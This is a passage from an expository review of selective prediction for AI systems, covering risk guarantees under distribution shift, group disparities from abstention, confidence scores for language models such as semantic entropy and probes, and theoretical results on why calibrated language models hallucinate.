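Suppose 90% of the inputs a system answers are routine, with a 2% error rate, and the other 10% are unusual, with a 20% error rate. The selective risk is 3.8%, which is within a 5% target. If unusual inputs become half of those it answers, the risk rises to 11%, even though its error rate on each kind hasn't changed. The bound holds only for the old mixture.

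If the operator knows the new mixture, reweighting the calibration data can fix this. Giving each unusual example a weight of 5 and each routine one a weight of 5/9 reproduces the even split. This works only if the error rate within each kind stays the same. The uneven weights also make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 accepted examples give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. Yu and Liu point out that existing weighted methods control losses over all inputs, not selective risk.

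Another repair, adaptive conformal inference, moves the cut-off as graded cases arrive, raising it after too many errors and lowering it after too few. The operator must learn soon after each answer whether it was right. The method controls the error rate only as a long-run average, so the rate can be high while the cut-off adjusts.

Kotte tested 16 transfers between data sets where the base risk exceeded the target. Fixed cut-offs missed the target in 14, and so did an adaptive version at all seven step sizes. This is weak evidence against adaptive methods, because the update that Kotte prints lowers the cut-off when recent losses are high, which lets more answers through. A separate monitor, which received the correct answer for every input, did not certify any of the 16 transfers. Where the target was attainable, it still let the system answer 65% to 97% of inputs.

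Incorrect calibration labels can cause a similar failure even when the inputs don't change. In the database system that Liu and colleagues studied, an answer was automatically labeled correct if its query returned the expected result on one database, but two queries with different meanings can return the same result by coincidence. The nominal limit was 10% wrong answers among all questions, but experts who graded two of the models put the true rates at 20.0% and 17.2%.

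### Groups that the average conceals

A guarantee on average risk can also hold while one group of people receives mostly wrong answers. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that abstention can widen the gap in accuracy between groups while improving average accuracy. The paper explains this using the margin, which is the confidence score, taken as positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. A cut-off of τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. A group's accuracy improves only if the removed answers are wrong more often than the remaining ones.

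Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The majority, 90% of inputs, has a mean of 1, and the minority has a mean of −0.3. The minority's low mean could come from a pattern that holds for most of the training data but misleads the classifier on this group. A cut-off of 1 has these effects:

| | Coverage | Error rate without abstention | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
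| Majority | 52% | 16% | 4% |
| Minority | 34% | 62% | 71% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% | 9% |

Abstention more than halves the overall error rate but raises the minority's error rate. The minority, 10% of inputs, now accounts for more than half of the wrong answers. An operator who looks only at the bottom row would conclude that abstention works well.

*Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), summarising this work, notes that accuracy without abstention strongly indicates how large the disparity will be. In the normal example, a group that starts below 50% accuracy becomes less accurate as the cut-off rises. Jones and colleagues found that selective classification can work well on models whose accuracy without abstention is equal across groups. One way to train towards equal accuracy is group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group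 instead of the average loss.

Other proposals change the rule for abstaining. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) analyses how to minimise errors under a limit on abstention and a fairness constraint. A system by Lenders and colleagues checks whether a prediction fits a pattern of discrimination and whether similar people from a favoured group receive better outcomes. It can withhold a confident prediction that looks unfair and tell a human reviewer why. It reverses predictions that look both unfair and uncertain, so some people receive a changed decision without review.

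An operator who knows each input's group can also calibrate a separate cut-off for every group, which gives each group its own guarantee but requires much more data. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in every one of 20 groups takes 597 error-free answers per group, or 11,940 in total, compared with 299 for a single guarantee on the average.

Separate guarantees also lead to different abstention rates across groups. With a 5% error target for each group in the normal example, even a perfect selector would have to abstain on 11% of majority inputs and 60% of minority inputs. Jones and colleagues left the fairness of unequal coverage to future work.

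## Where a language model's confidence score comes from

A guarantee based on held-out data requires a confidence score. An image classifier produces one with every prediction, because it assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. A language model instead assigns probabilities to strings of text. The probability of one correct answer can be split among hundreds of wordings, and a familiar false sentence can be more probable than an unusual true one.

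### Questions with a fixed list of answers

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied a system that answered questions by picking a stretch of a given passage. It still had a finite list of possible answers, so it could give each one a probability. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other collections, such as news or trivia questions. The system got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 18% to 48% of those in the other collections.

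The obvious confidence score is the probability of the chosen answer. At a score of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, compared with about 45% of answers to questions from other sources. A single cut-off for a mixture of the two therefore accepts too many answers to unfamiliar questions. When all the questions came from one source, the score did about as well as the alternative that Kamath and colleagues proposed.

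Their alternative was a second model that predicted whether the answer was right. It used seven numbers: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest probabilities. Its training data included questions from a third collection, separate from SQuAD and the one in the test. The table gives averages over 20 pairings of collections.

| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
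|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The best version closed about 30% of the gap to a perfect ordering at 80% accuracy and 18% at 90%. Strict grading accounts for some of the remaining gap. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers from one pairing that had been marked wrong and found that 62 were acceptable.

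### Token probabilities

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model picks one at a time. The probability of a whole answer s = s₁, s₂, … to a question x is the product

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) · p(s₂ | s₁, x) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) · …

The product of an answer's token probabilities requires no extra computation, but it falls as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.9 for both. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this correction assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

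Neither version separates uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The top answer scores only 0.5, although the two answers naming Paris total 0.9.

### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the wording problem by turning each open question into a true-or-false question. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, and offers the options "True" and "False". The score, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compute it from the model's raw scores for the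 two words:

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ_True − ℓ_False))).

A difference of 2 between the raw scores gives 0.88.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding twenty examples improved the calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when the answers came from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own wrong answers are ones it already rates as plausible.

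Terven and colleagues trained the score directly. They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, write four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, graded the answers automatically, and trained a small add-on to the model to predict the grades. The AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85 on new trivia questions and from 0.65 to 0.79 on questions people had typed into Google. The calibration did not carry over to the Google questions. Among answers the add-on rated above 65% likely to be right, 16% of the trivia answers and 46% of the Google answers were wrong. The automatic grading inflates both error rates because it marks correct answers wrong when they are worded unexpectedly.

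A system can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number or a phrase. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had four models state their confidence by choosing from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four, the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities of the answer options did. Ten phrases also allow only ten cut-offs, so many answers tie.

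### Agreement among samples

A model that picks its tokens at random can answer the same question several times. If the answers keep changing, at least some of them are wrong. Counting agreement requires deciding which answers mean the same thing, and Kuhn and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A smaller model trained to recognise implication checks both directions. On 300 answers that Kuhn and colleagues labelled by hand, it was right 93% of the time for one set of questions and 96% for another.
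3. Add up the probabilities within each group c and compute the entropy over groups, which they call semantic entropy:

SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c | x) · ln p(c | x).

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads over more meanings. In the Paris example, the entropy over wordings is 0.94 and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) also uses a version that needs no token probabilities. It estimates the probability of each group of answers with the same meaning from the group's share of the samples. Suppose a model answers "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" ten times, wording each answer differently. Six answers name St. Louis, which is correct. Three name Chicago, the original choice for those Games, and one names Paris, the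 host in 1900.

| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p · ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| Chicago | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Paris | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.898 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 = 2.30, whether the ten wordings named one city or ten. A system with a cut-off of 0.5 would abstain here, although the most common answer is right.

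The share of the largest group, 0.6 in this example, is a simpler score than entropy, and the two can rank questions differently. A six-to-four split between two cities has an entropy of 0.67, while six answers for one city and one each for four others have an entropy of 1.23. If the shares were true probabilities, the top answer would be equally likely to be right in both cases, so Chow's rule would treat them alike.

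The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the full date and another gave only the year, so the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the implication test with distances between numerical representations of the answers.

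Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question and models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its AUROC averaged 0.79. P(True) averaged 0.70, and entropy over wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal state each averaged within 0.01 of that. P(True) improved with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for more capable models.

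### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. One kind predicts semantic entropy from the prompt's activations alone, without drawing samples. Another predicts whether the answer will be right, and training it requires graded answers.

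Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of the second sort, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the fraction that were correct. Because P(IK) scores the question, a system can abstain before it writes an answer. But the score can be high when the model is only guessing. If asked for any composite number from 1 to 100, a model that picks a number at random is right about three times in four, so it gets a high score even if it can't identify composite numbers.

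After training on trivia alone, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.69 on programming tasks, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on predicting the last word of a story. When the training data also included stories, programming and arithmetic, its AUROC on stories rose to 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their trained classifier did worse when the test questions came from a different collection. Semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on graded answers.

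### Whether models act on their confidence

A confidence score extracted from a model may not affect what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues used 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, to test whether it does. They first required GPT-4o to pick an option, which gave them a confidence score for each question. They then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned it that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

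GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second. This confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant sources. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Results for Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen were similar.

GPT-4o chose its abstentions poorly. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Skipping the same number at random would have left accuracy at 63.7%, and perfect selection would have left no errors among the questions it answered. An external cut-off on its option probabilities would probably have worked much better, since their AUROC on a separate set of questions was 0.90.

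To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it ran. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, took the difference, and added or subtracted multiples of it on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2% without intervention, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the best answer and the abstain option, so the change may act partly on the tendency to abstain rather than on confidence in the answer.

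Stated confidence and option probabilities were only weakly correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. Decisions to abstain therefore depend on more than the option probabilities.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of the network that weigh answering against abstaining. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, such as questions about a passage that lacks the needed fact. Just before the model's first token, they compared the highest raw score of any token that begins an ordinary answer with the highest of any token that begins a phrase like "I don't know":

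Δ(x) = z_answer − z_abstain.

The sign of Δ matched the model's eventual choice 97.6% of the time. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones (average AUROC 0.81), but for 27% of the unanswerable questions its sign still predicted that the model would answer.

Each component in these networks' layers adds its output to a running total so, with one approximation, Δ is a sum of the components' contributions. Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by an adjustable factor and trained the factors to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to increase all the factors, and separately to decrease them all. Typically, about 5% of components resisted this pressure. Contributions in favour of answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers. Those in favour of abstaining came mostly later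 and were often too weak to reverse the total.

Amplifying the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the answering components had the opposite effects. Removing the answering components, however, turned far more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

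A small classifier using the separate contributions made the right choice 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.53 on this task, close to chance. A model can repeat the same unfounded answer to an unanswerable question and vary its answers to an answerable one. Kamath and colleagues had similarly found in 2020 that scores that predicted errors fairly well barely detected unanswerable questions. The study by Nguyen and colleagues does not establish whether the same components respond when the model gets an answerable question wrong.

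### Errors that every sample repeats

If all ten samples about the 1904 Olympics name Chicago, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten named St. Louis, the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They state that it doesn't detect errors a model learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

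Ten matching samples are weaker evidence of a model's certainty than they seem. A model that gives an answer with probability 0.74 will produce it ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so a quarter of the probability may lie on other answers. Drawing more samples or checking the token probabilities can reveal this uncertainty, but neither can detect a false answer if the model gives it a probability close to 1.

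*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such errors matter by comparing semantic entropy with a probe trained on graded answers, using four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC on trivia questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
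| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Many of Qwen's answers had a semantic entropy of zero, including some wrong ones. The probe gave these answers a range of scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

Ties at zero entropy limit how low the error rate can go. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have zero entropy and 48 of those answers are wrong. Even with the strictest cut-off on entropy, the system answers all 400 with a selective risk of 12%, so it can't meet a 5% target. If a probe flags 100 of the 400 as risky and these include 36 of the errors, the system can answer the other 300 with 12 errors, or 4%. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral on biomedical questions, where the entropy-based scores could not bring the risk down to 15% without giving up nearly all coverage. Combining entropy with the probe lowered the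 floor. The combination usually beat entropy alone across the three question sets, but on the hardest set, which was medical, it didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its error targets.

The probe helps because it is trained on graded answers, which add information from outside the model. Its only input is the activations for the question, so it can learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, but it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. It may therefore miss an isolated false answer on a subject the model usually gets right. P(True) and stated confidence do take the answer into account, but they rely on the same training that produced the error. The activations may also hold no better information than the model's output probabilities. When Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations just before it answered, the probes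 predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its option probabilities.

Comparing answers from several models can expose an error that only one of them makes, but models trained on similar text may make the same error. Checking the answer against a reliable document can catch a shared error too, if such a document exists and the system finds it. A probe trained on graded answers also depends on the accuracy of the answer key. If the key wrongly lists Chicago as the correct answer, the probe will learn to assign high confidence when the model answers Chicago.

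## Why a language model that always answers must sometimes hallucinate

Confidence scores help a system catch false statements after a language model has produced them. Separate theoretical work explains why a model produces them even after training on error-free text. The proofs also show what a model would have to give up to avoid them.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) studies a deliberately easy case. Every training document is true, contains at most one factual claim, and is drawn independently from the same source. The model writes without a prompt. The paper considers only arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch on which day, because their truth can't be inferred from other documents. It also assumes that false claims far outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every unseen claim is equally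 likely to be true.

The result depends on the missing mass, which is the chance that the next document from the source will state a fact absent from the training data. Nobody can observe this directly, but it is close to the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, an estimate by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one of the n statements at random and its fact appears only there, that fact would be new to someone who had read the other n − 1. The average share of these one-time facts among n statements therefore equals the average missing mass after n − 1.

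Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Twenty celebrities appear 25 times each, 100 lesser-known people appear three times each, and 200 people, the singletons, appear once each. Singletons account for 200 of the 1,000 statements, so the next statement has an estimated 20% chance of being about someone new. A model that imitates the source will also write about new people 20% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays, so it guesses the right date one time in 365, and about 19.9% of its statements are false. Even a model that remembers all 200 singletons perfectly would make these errors, because they are about people who never appeared in the training data.

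"Imitates the source" here means a kind of calibration that compares how often the model produces a claim with how often the source does. Calibration in earlier sections compared a stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. Kalai and Vempala require that, among all claims the model produces with probability z, the average probability in the source is also z. This requirement is weak enough that a model that produces every possible claim equally often meets it.

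With probability at least 99%, their bound is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 · (true claims / false claims) − 7/√n.

The proof first shows that a calibrated model must give unseen claims nearly as much total probability as the source does. Few unseen claims are true, and the model can't distinguish them from the false ones, so nearly all of that probability falls on false claims. The proof then replaces the missing mass with the singleton share, which introduces the last term.

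With one true date for every 364 false ones, the third term is 300/364 = 0.82, so the bound guarantees nothing about birthdays. It is more useful for claims that can be false in far more ways, such as claims about lunch, where the food, place, date and reason can all vary. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears only once, a calibrated model will make up about half of the lunch posts it writes.

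No general lower bound on the hallucination rate could be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that usually repeats training facts but, at a frequency equal to the singleton share, picks an unseen claim at random. This model is close to calibrated with high probability, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton share.

Under the theory, hallucination rates should vary by kind of fact. References to books and articles usually appear many times, so few should be singletons, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent them. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of invented references. The estimate is harder to apply to a real corpus than to the birthday example, because real documents aren't independent and developers remove duplicates before training, which can turn repeated facts into singletons.

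### From producing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and may say "I don't know". They compare producing a response with judging whether a given response is valid, which seems easier. In the judging task, half of the examples are valid responses drawn from the training source, and half are plausible wrong responses picked uniformly at random.

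Any language model can serve as a judge. For a question c, let V_c be the set of valid responses and E_c the set of plausible wrong ones. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/min|E_c|, where the minimum is over all questions. If the training source contains no errors, every model satisfies

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − μ.

- err is the probability that the model produces a wrong response.
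- err_iiv is the share of examples that the judge misclassifies. The subscript stands for "Is it valid?".
- max|V_c| / min|E_c| is the largest number of valid responses to any question, divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For birthdays it is 2/364, since the right date and "I don't know" both count as valid.
- μ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the judge would accept the model's own responses and how often it would accept responses from the source.

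The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. For simplicity, suppose there is only one question. The judge accepts a wrong response only if the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|. That response makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judge's test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The judge can also reject valid responses. If those it rejects have a total probability of b in the source, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The model assigns a total probability of at least b − μ to the responses that the judge rejects. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Wrong responses therefore have a total probability of at least b − μ − |V|/|E|. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

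### How "I don't know" escapes the bound

Suppose users ask about 100 people equally often, and the model has learned the birthdays of 80 of them. Every response in the training source gives a date, and none is "I don't know". The table compares three ways of handling the other 20 people. The last column shows the model's average loss on new text from the source, where the loss on each response is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The goal of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, is to make this loss small.

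| Response about the 20 unknown people | Wrong responses | μ | Lower bound on wrong responses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% | 1.18 |
| "I don't know" 90% of the time, otherwise a random date | 2.0% | 0.18 | 1.5% | 1.64 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.20 | none | infinite |

The judge misclassifies 10% of its examples in every row because it rejects the right date for each unknown person. Only μ changes between rows. The abstaining models output "I don't know" more often than the source does, so they are miscalibrated, and the bound falls by the amount of that miscalibration.

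Abstaining loses very few correct answers. Random dates would be right for 0.05 of the 20 people on average, so the model in the last row avoids nearly 20 errors per 100 questions and loses one correct answer in about 1,800 questions. The main drawback is a worse fit to the text, which pretraining penalises. The example also assumes that the model's confidence score can distinguish the 20 people whose dates it hasn't learned from the other 80. Without a good score, the model would also abstain on some of those 80.

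Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect a small μ after pretraining. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the responses above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. A model flexible enough to do this should therefore end up with μ near zero. As evidence, they reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Those measurements concern the probabilities of four answer options, so they support the argument only indirectly.

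Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't by itself prevent hallucination. A calibrated model would then abstain as often as the phrase appears in the text, but the people who wrote it were describing their own ignorance, which may have little to do with what the model has learned.

For arbitrary facts, the inequality leads to a new bound based on singletons, which now means questions that the training data answers exactly once. The proof uses the fact that training reveals nothing about the answer to an unseen question, so nature might as well choose that answer after training has finished. On average, the judge is then right only half the time on such questions, and 2 · err_iiv is at least about the missing mass. With N training examples and a singleton share s, the bound for birthdays is, with probability at least 99%,

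err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − μ.

With 100 million examples, s = 20% and μ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most 20.1% in this case. The 2/364 replaces the 0.82 that made the earlier bound useless for birthdays. But with only 1,000 examples, the term containing N exceeds 2, so the new bound is useless too.

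The inequality also covers errors that don't come from ignorance, because the judge also fails when the model is too simple for the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of", because the pronoun is too far back. Kalai and colleagues show that such a model errs at least half the time on an even mix of this sentence and its "He" version. A better model would help, but more data wouldn't. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

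### Valid output or full coverage

Another line of theory leaves out probabilities and studies whether a learner can ever stop making errors. In a model that dates to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work, a language is an infinite set of strings, and an opponent secretly picks a language from a known list. The opponent then reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. Gold and Dana Angluin showed that for most interesting lists, no learner is guaranteed to eventually settle on the right language.

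In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found that producing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language. For any countable list of candidate languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), they gave an algorithm that eventually outputs only new, valid strings. It arranges candidates in a chain, each contained in the one before, and the true language eventually joins the chain and stays there. Every candidate further down is then contained in the true language, so its strings are valid, even though the algorithm never identifies the true language.

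For example, suppose the strings are integers. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each i, the set of integers from −i upward. A learner that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen is never wrong, because every candidate that fits the examples contains that number. This is the same kind of caution as answering only where all the surviving rules agree, and it has a similar drawback. Once the learner has seen −1 or any larger number, it never outputs another negative number, although infinitely many unseen ones may be valid.

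In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) say that a generator has breadth if, as the training data grows, the probability that it can produce every unseen valid string approaches 1. They prove that if no learner can identify the languages on a list, no generator in a large class can have breadth and also avoid invalid strings. The class includes every generator that produces text one token at a time.

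In the example, an opponent can defeat any learner that tries to do both. The opponent first reveals numbers from −1 upward. Since −1 may be the lowest valid number, the learner must eventually stop producing anything below it. The opponent then reveals −2 and continues until the learner stops producing anything below −2, then reveals −3, and so on. The language turns out to be all the integers, and the learner has wrongly excluded valid numbers infinitely often.

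The general proof is by contradiction. If a generator could produce every unseen valid string and no invalid ones, comparing what it can and can't produce with each candidate language would identify the correct language, which is impossible. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this both for random examples and for examples chosen by an opponent.

Their criterion is much stricter than a hallucination rate. A generator fails if it has any chance, however small, of producing an invalid string. It also fails the breadth requirement if it misses a single valid string. They also consider a relaxed version that lets the generator miss finitely many valid strings, but this is also impossible to meet, at least for generators that eventually stop changing.

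Examples of invalid strings remove the conflict for every countable list. In the integer example, the learner can assume that all integers are valid until it sees one marked invalid, and then exclude that number and everything below it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining on which outputs are wrong may help in a similar way.

### Errors that never stop but become rare

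Practical systems can tolerate some errors if they are rare enough. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the learner keep making errors forever, but on at most a fraction β of steps in the long run. They measure breadth as the fraction of the language that the learner eventually produces. For countable collections of languages, earlier work by Kleinberg and Wei achieves a breadth of one half with finitely many errors, and one half is the most that any algorithm can guarantee when it may not reuse the opponent's examples. Allowing more errors can therefore help only for uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to put in a numbered list, even an infinite one.

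One collection of languages uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When the opponent reveals a string from some node, the other strings at that node must also be valid, so the learner can safely output one of them. The learner has to guess only when the opponent has revealed every string at the node, and the opponent can then take whichever branch the learner didn't guess.

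The opponent can force an error at every node in this way, so the errors never stop. But each node takes one more step to reveal than the one before. Revealing the first 100 nodes takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 steps, in which the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 2%. After 500,500 steps it has made at most 1,000 errors, or 0.2%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero.

For other collections, the error rate can't fall below a fixed level. One collection with a minimum of 25% has each node contribute 100 strings to the language. Of these, 76 are the same for every language that passes through the node, and the opponent chooses the other 24 from a pool of 200. If the opponent reveals the 76 common strings first, the learner can output a valid string at 75 of the 100 steps and has to guess at the other 25. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for every possible error rate above zero, some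 collection has that rate as its minimum. The minimum is 100% for the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, because the opponent can make every output wrong by always revealing a number larger than any the learner has produced.

These errors occur because the learner must output something at every step. In both tree examples, it can tell when it has run out of safe strings, so it would make no errors if it could abstain at those steps. Its abstention rate would fall towards zero in the first example and be at most 25% in the second. For the sets of whole numbers, it would have to abstain every time.

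A higher error rate doesn't always allow more breadth. For any breadth α up to one half and any error rate β above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which a learner can achieve breadth α with error rate β. No learner for that collection can exceed breadth α, even if it errs all the time, or get its error rate below β, even if it covers almost nothing.

### Which systems the theorems cover

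These theorems don't show that every language system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never makes a false statement. The probabilistic bounds don't apply to it because its responses don't match the distribution of ordinary text, and it avoids the conflict with breadth because it can say very little.

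The bounds therefore apply most directly to base models, which have only been pretrained. Developers then train them further, often to reduce hallucination, and this can also reduce calibration. The later training does not necessarily remove the errors, and Kalai and colleagues also argue that common tests discourage abstention by rewarding guesses. Looking facts up helps when the system can find them. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a document it has been given, since a system that can check each claim against the document can filter out those that fail.

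How these theories define truth also limits what they prove. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth. Under their definition, a statement is a fact if the source could produce it and a hallucination if not. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct sentence that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as a hallucination.

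This objection is weaker than it first seems, because Kalai and Vempala say that they equate facts with the source's statements only to simplify the notation and that their results hold without this. The 2025 version also allows valid responses that the source never gives. Both proofs for arbitrary facts depend on the model being unable to tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. But anyone who measures hallucination by checking whether a statement appears in the training source will count some correct statements as errors.

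Das and Srivastava also ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement not in its training data. Calibration and a large missing mass together imply innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability. Hallucination also implies innovation, because all the training statements are true, so any false statement must be new. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements.

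The link between innovation and hallucination follows from the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Let q be that probability and g the innovation rate. However the model chooses its new statements, on average a share q of them will be true, so

expected hallucination rate = g · (1 − q).

If 5% of a model's statements are new and one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, the expected hallucination rate is just under 5%. This calculation doesn't use the size of the training set. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakens as the training set grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. They ruled this out only by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Das and Srivastava rule it out without that assumption, showing that more data alone won't stop a model from hallucinating if it makes new statements.

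In Kalai and Vempala's framework, text without a factual claim counts as already seen, so abstaining doesn't count as innovation. A model that only repeats claims from its training data, and otherwise makes none, therefore avoids hallucination but never states a new truth.

The restriction applies only to facts that can't be worked out from others. "17 < 124,398" may appear nowhere in the training text, yet a model that has learned arithmetic can tell that it is more likely to be true than "17 > 124,398". The formula doesn't apply here because unseen statements are no longer equally likely to be true. A model has no similar way to tell an invented book title from a real one it hasn't seen. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model might learn to distinguish the two kinds of statement and so produce new inequalities without making up titles, but they leave open how to train one to do so.

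## Declining whole answers under a bound on hallucination

From 2023 on, researchers combined confidence scores for generated text with calibration on held-out questions, so that a question-answering system could abstain when necessary to keep its errors within a stated limit. Guaranteeing that limit for free text requires someone to decide whether each calibration answer is right.

### Conformal abstention

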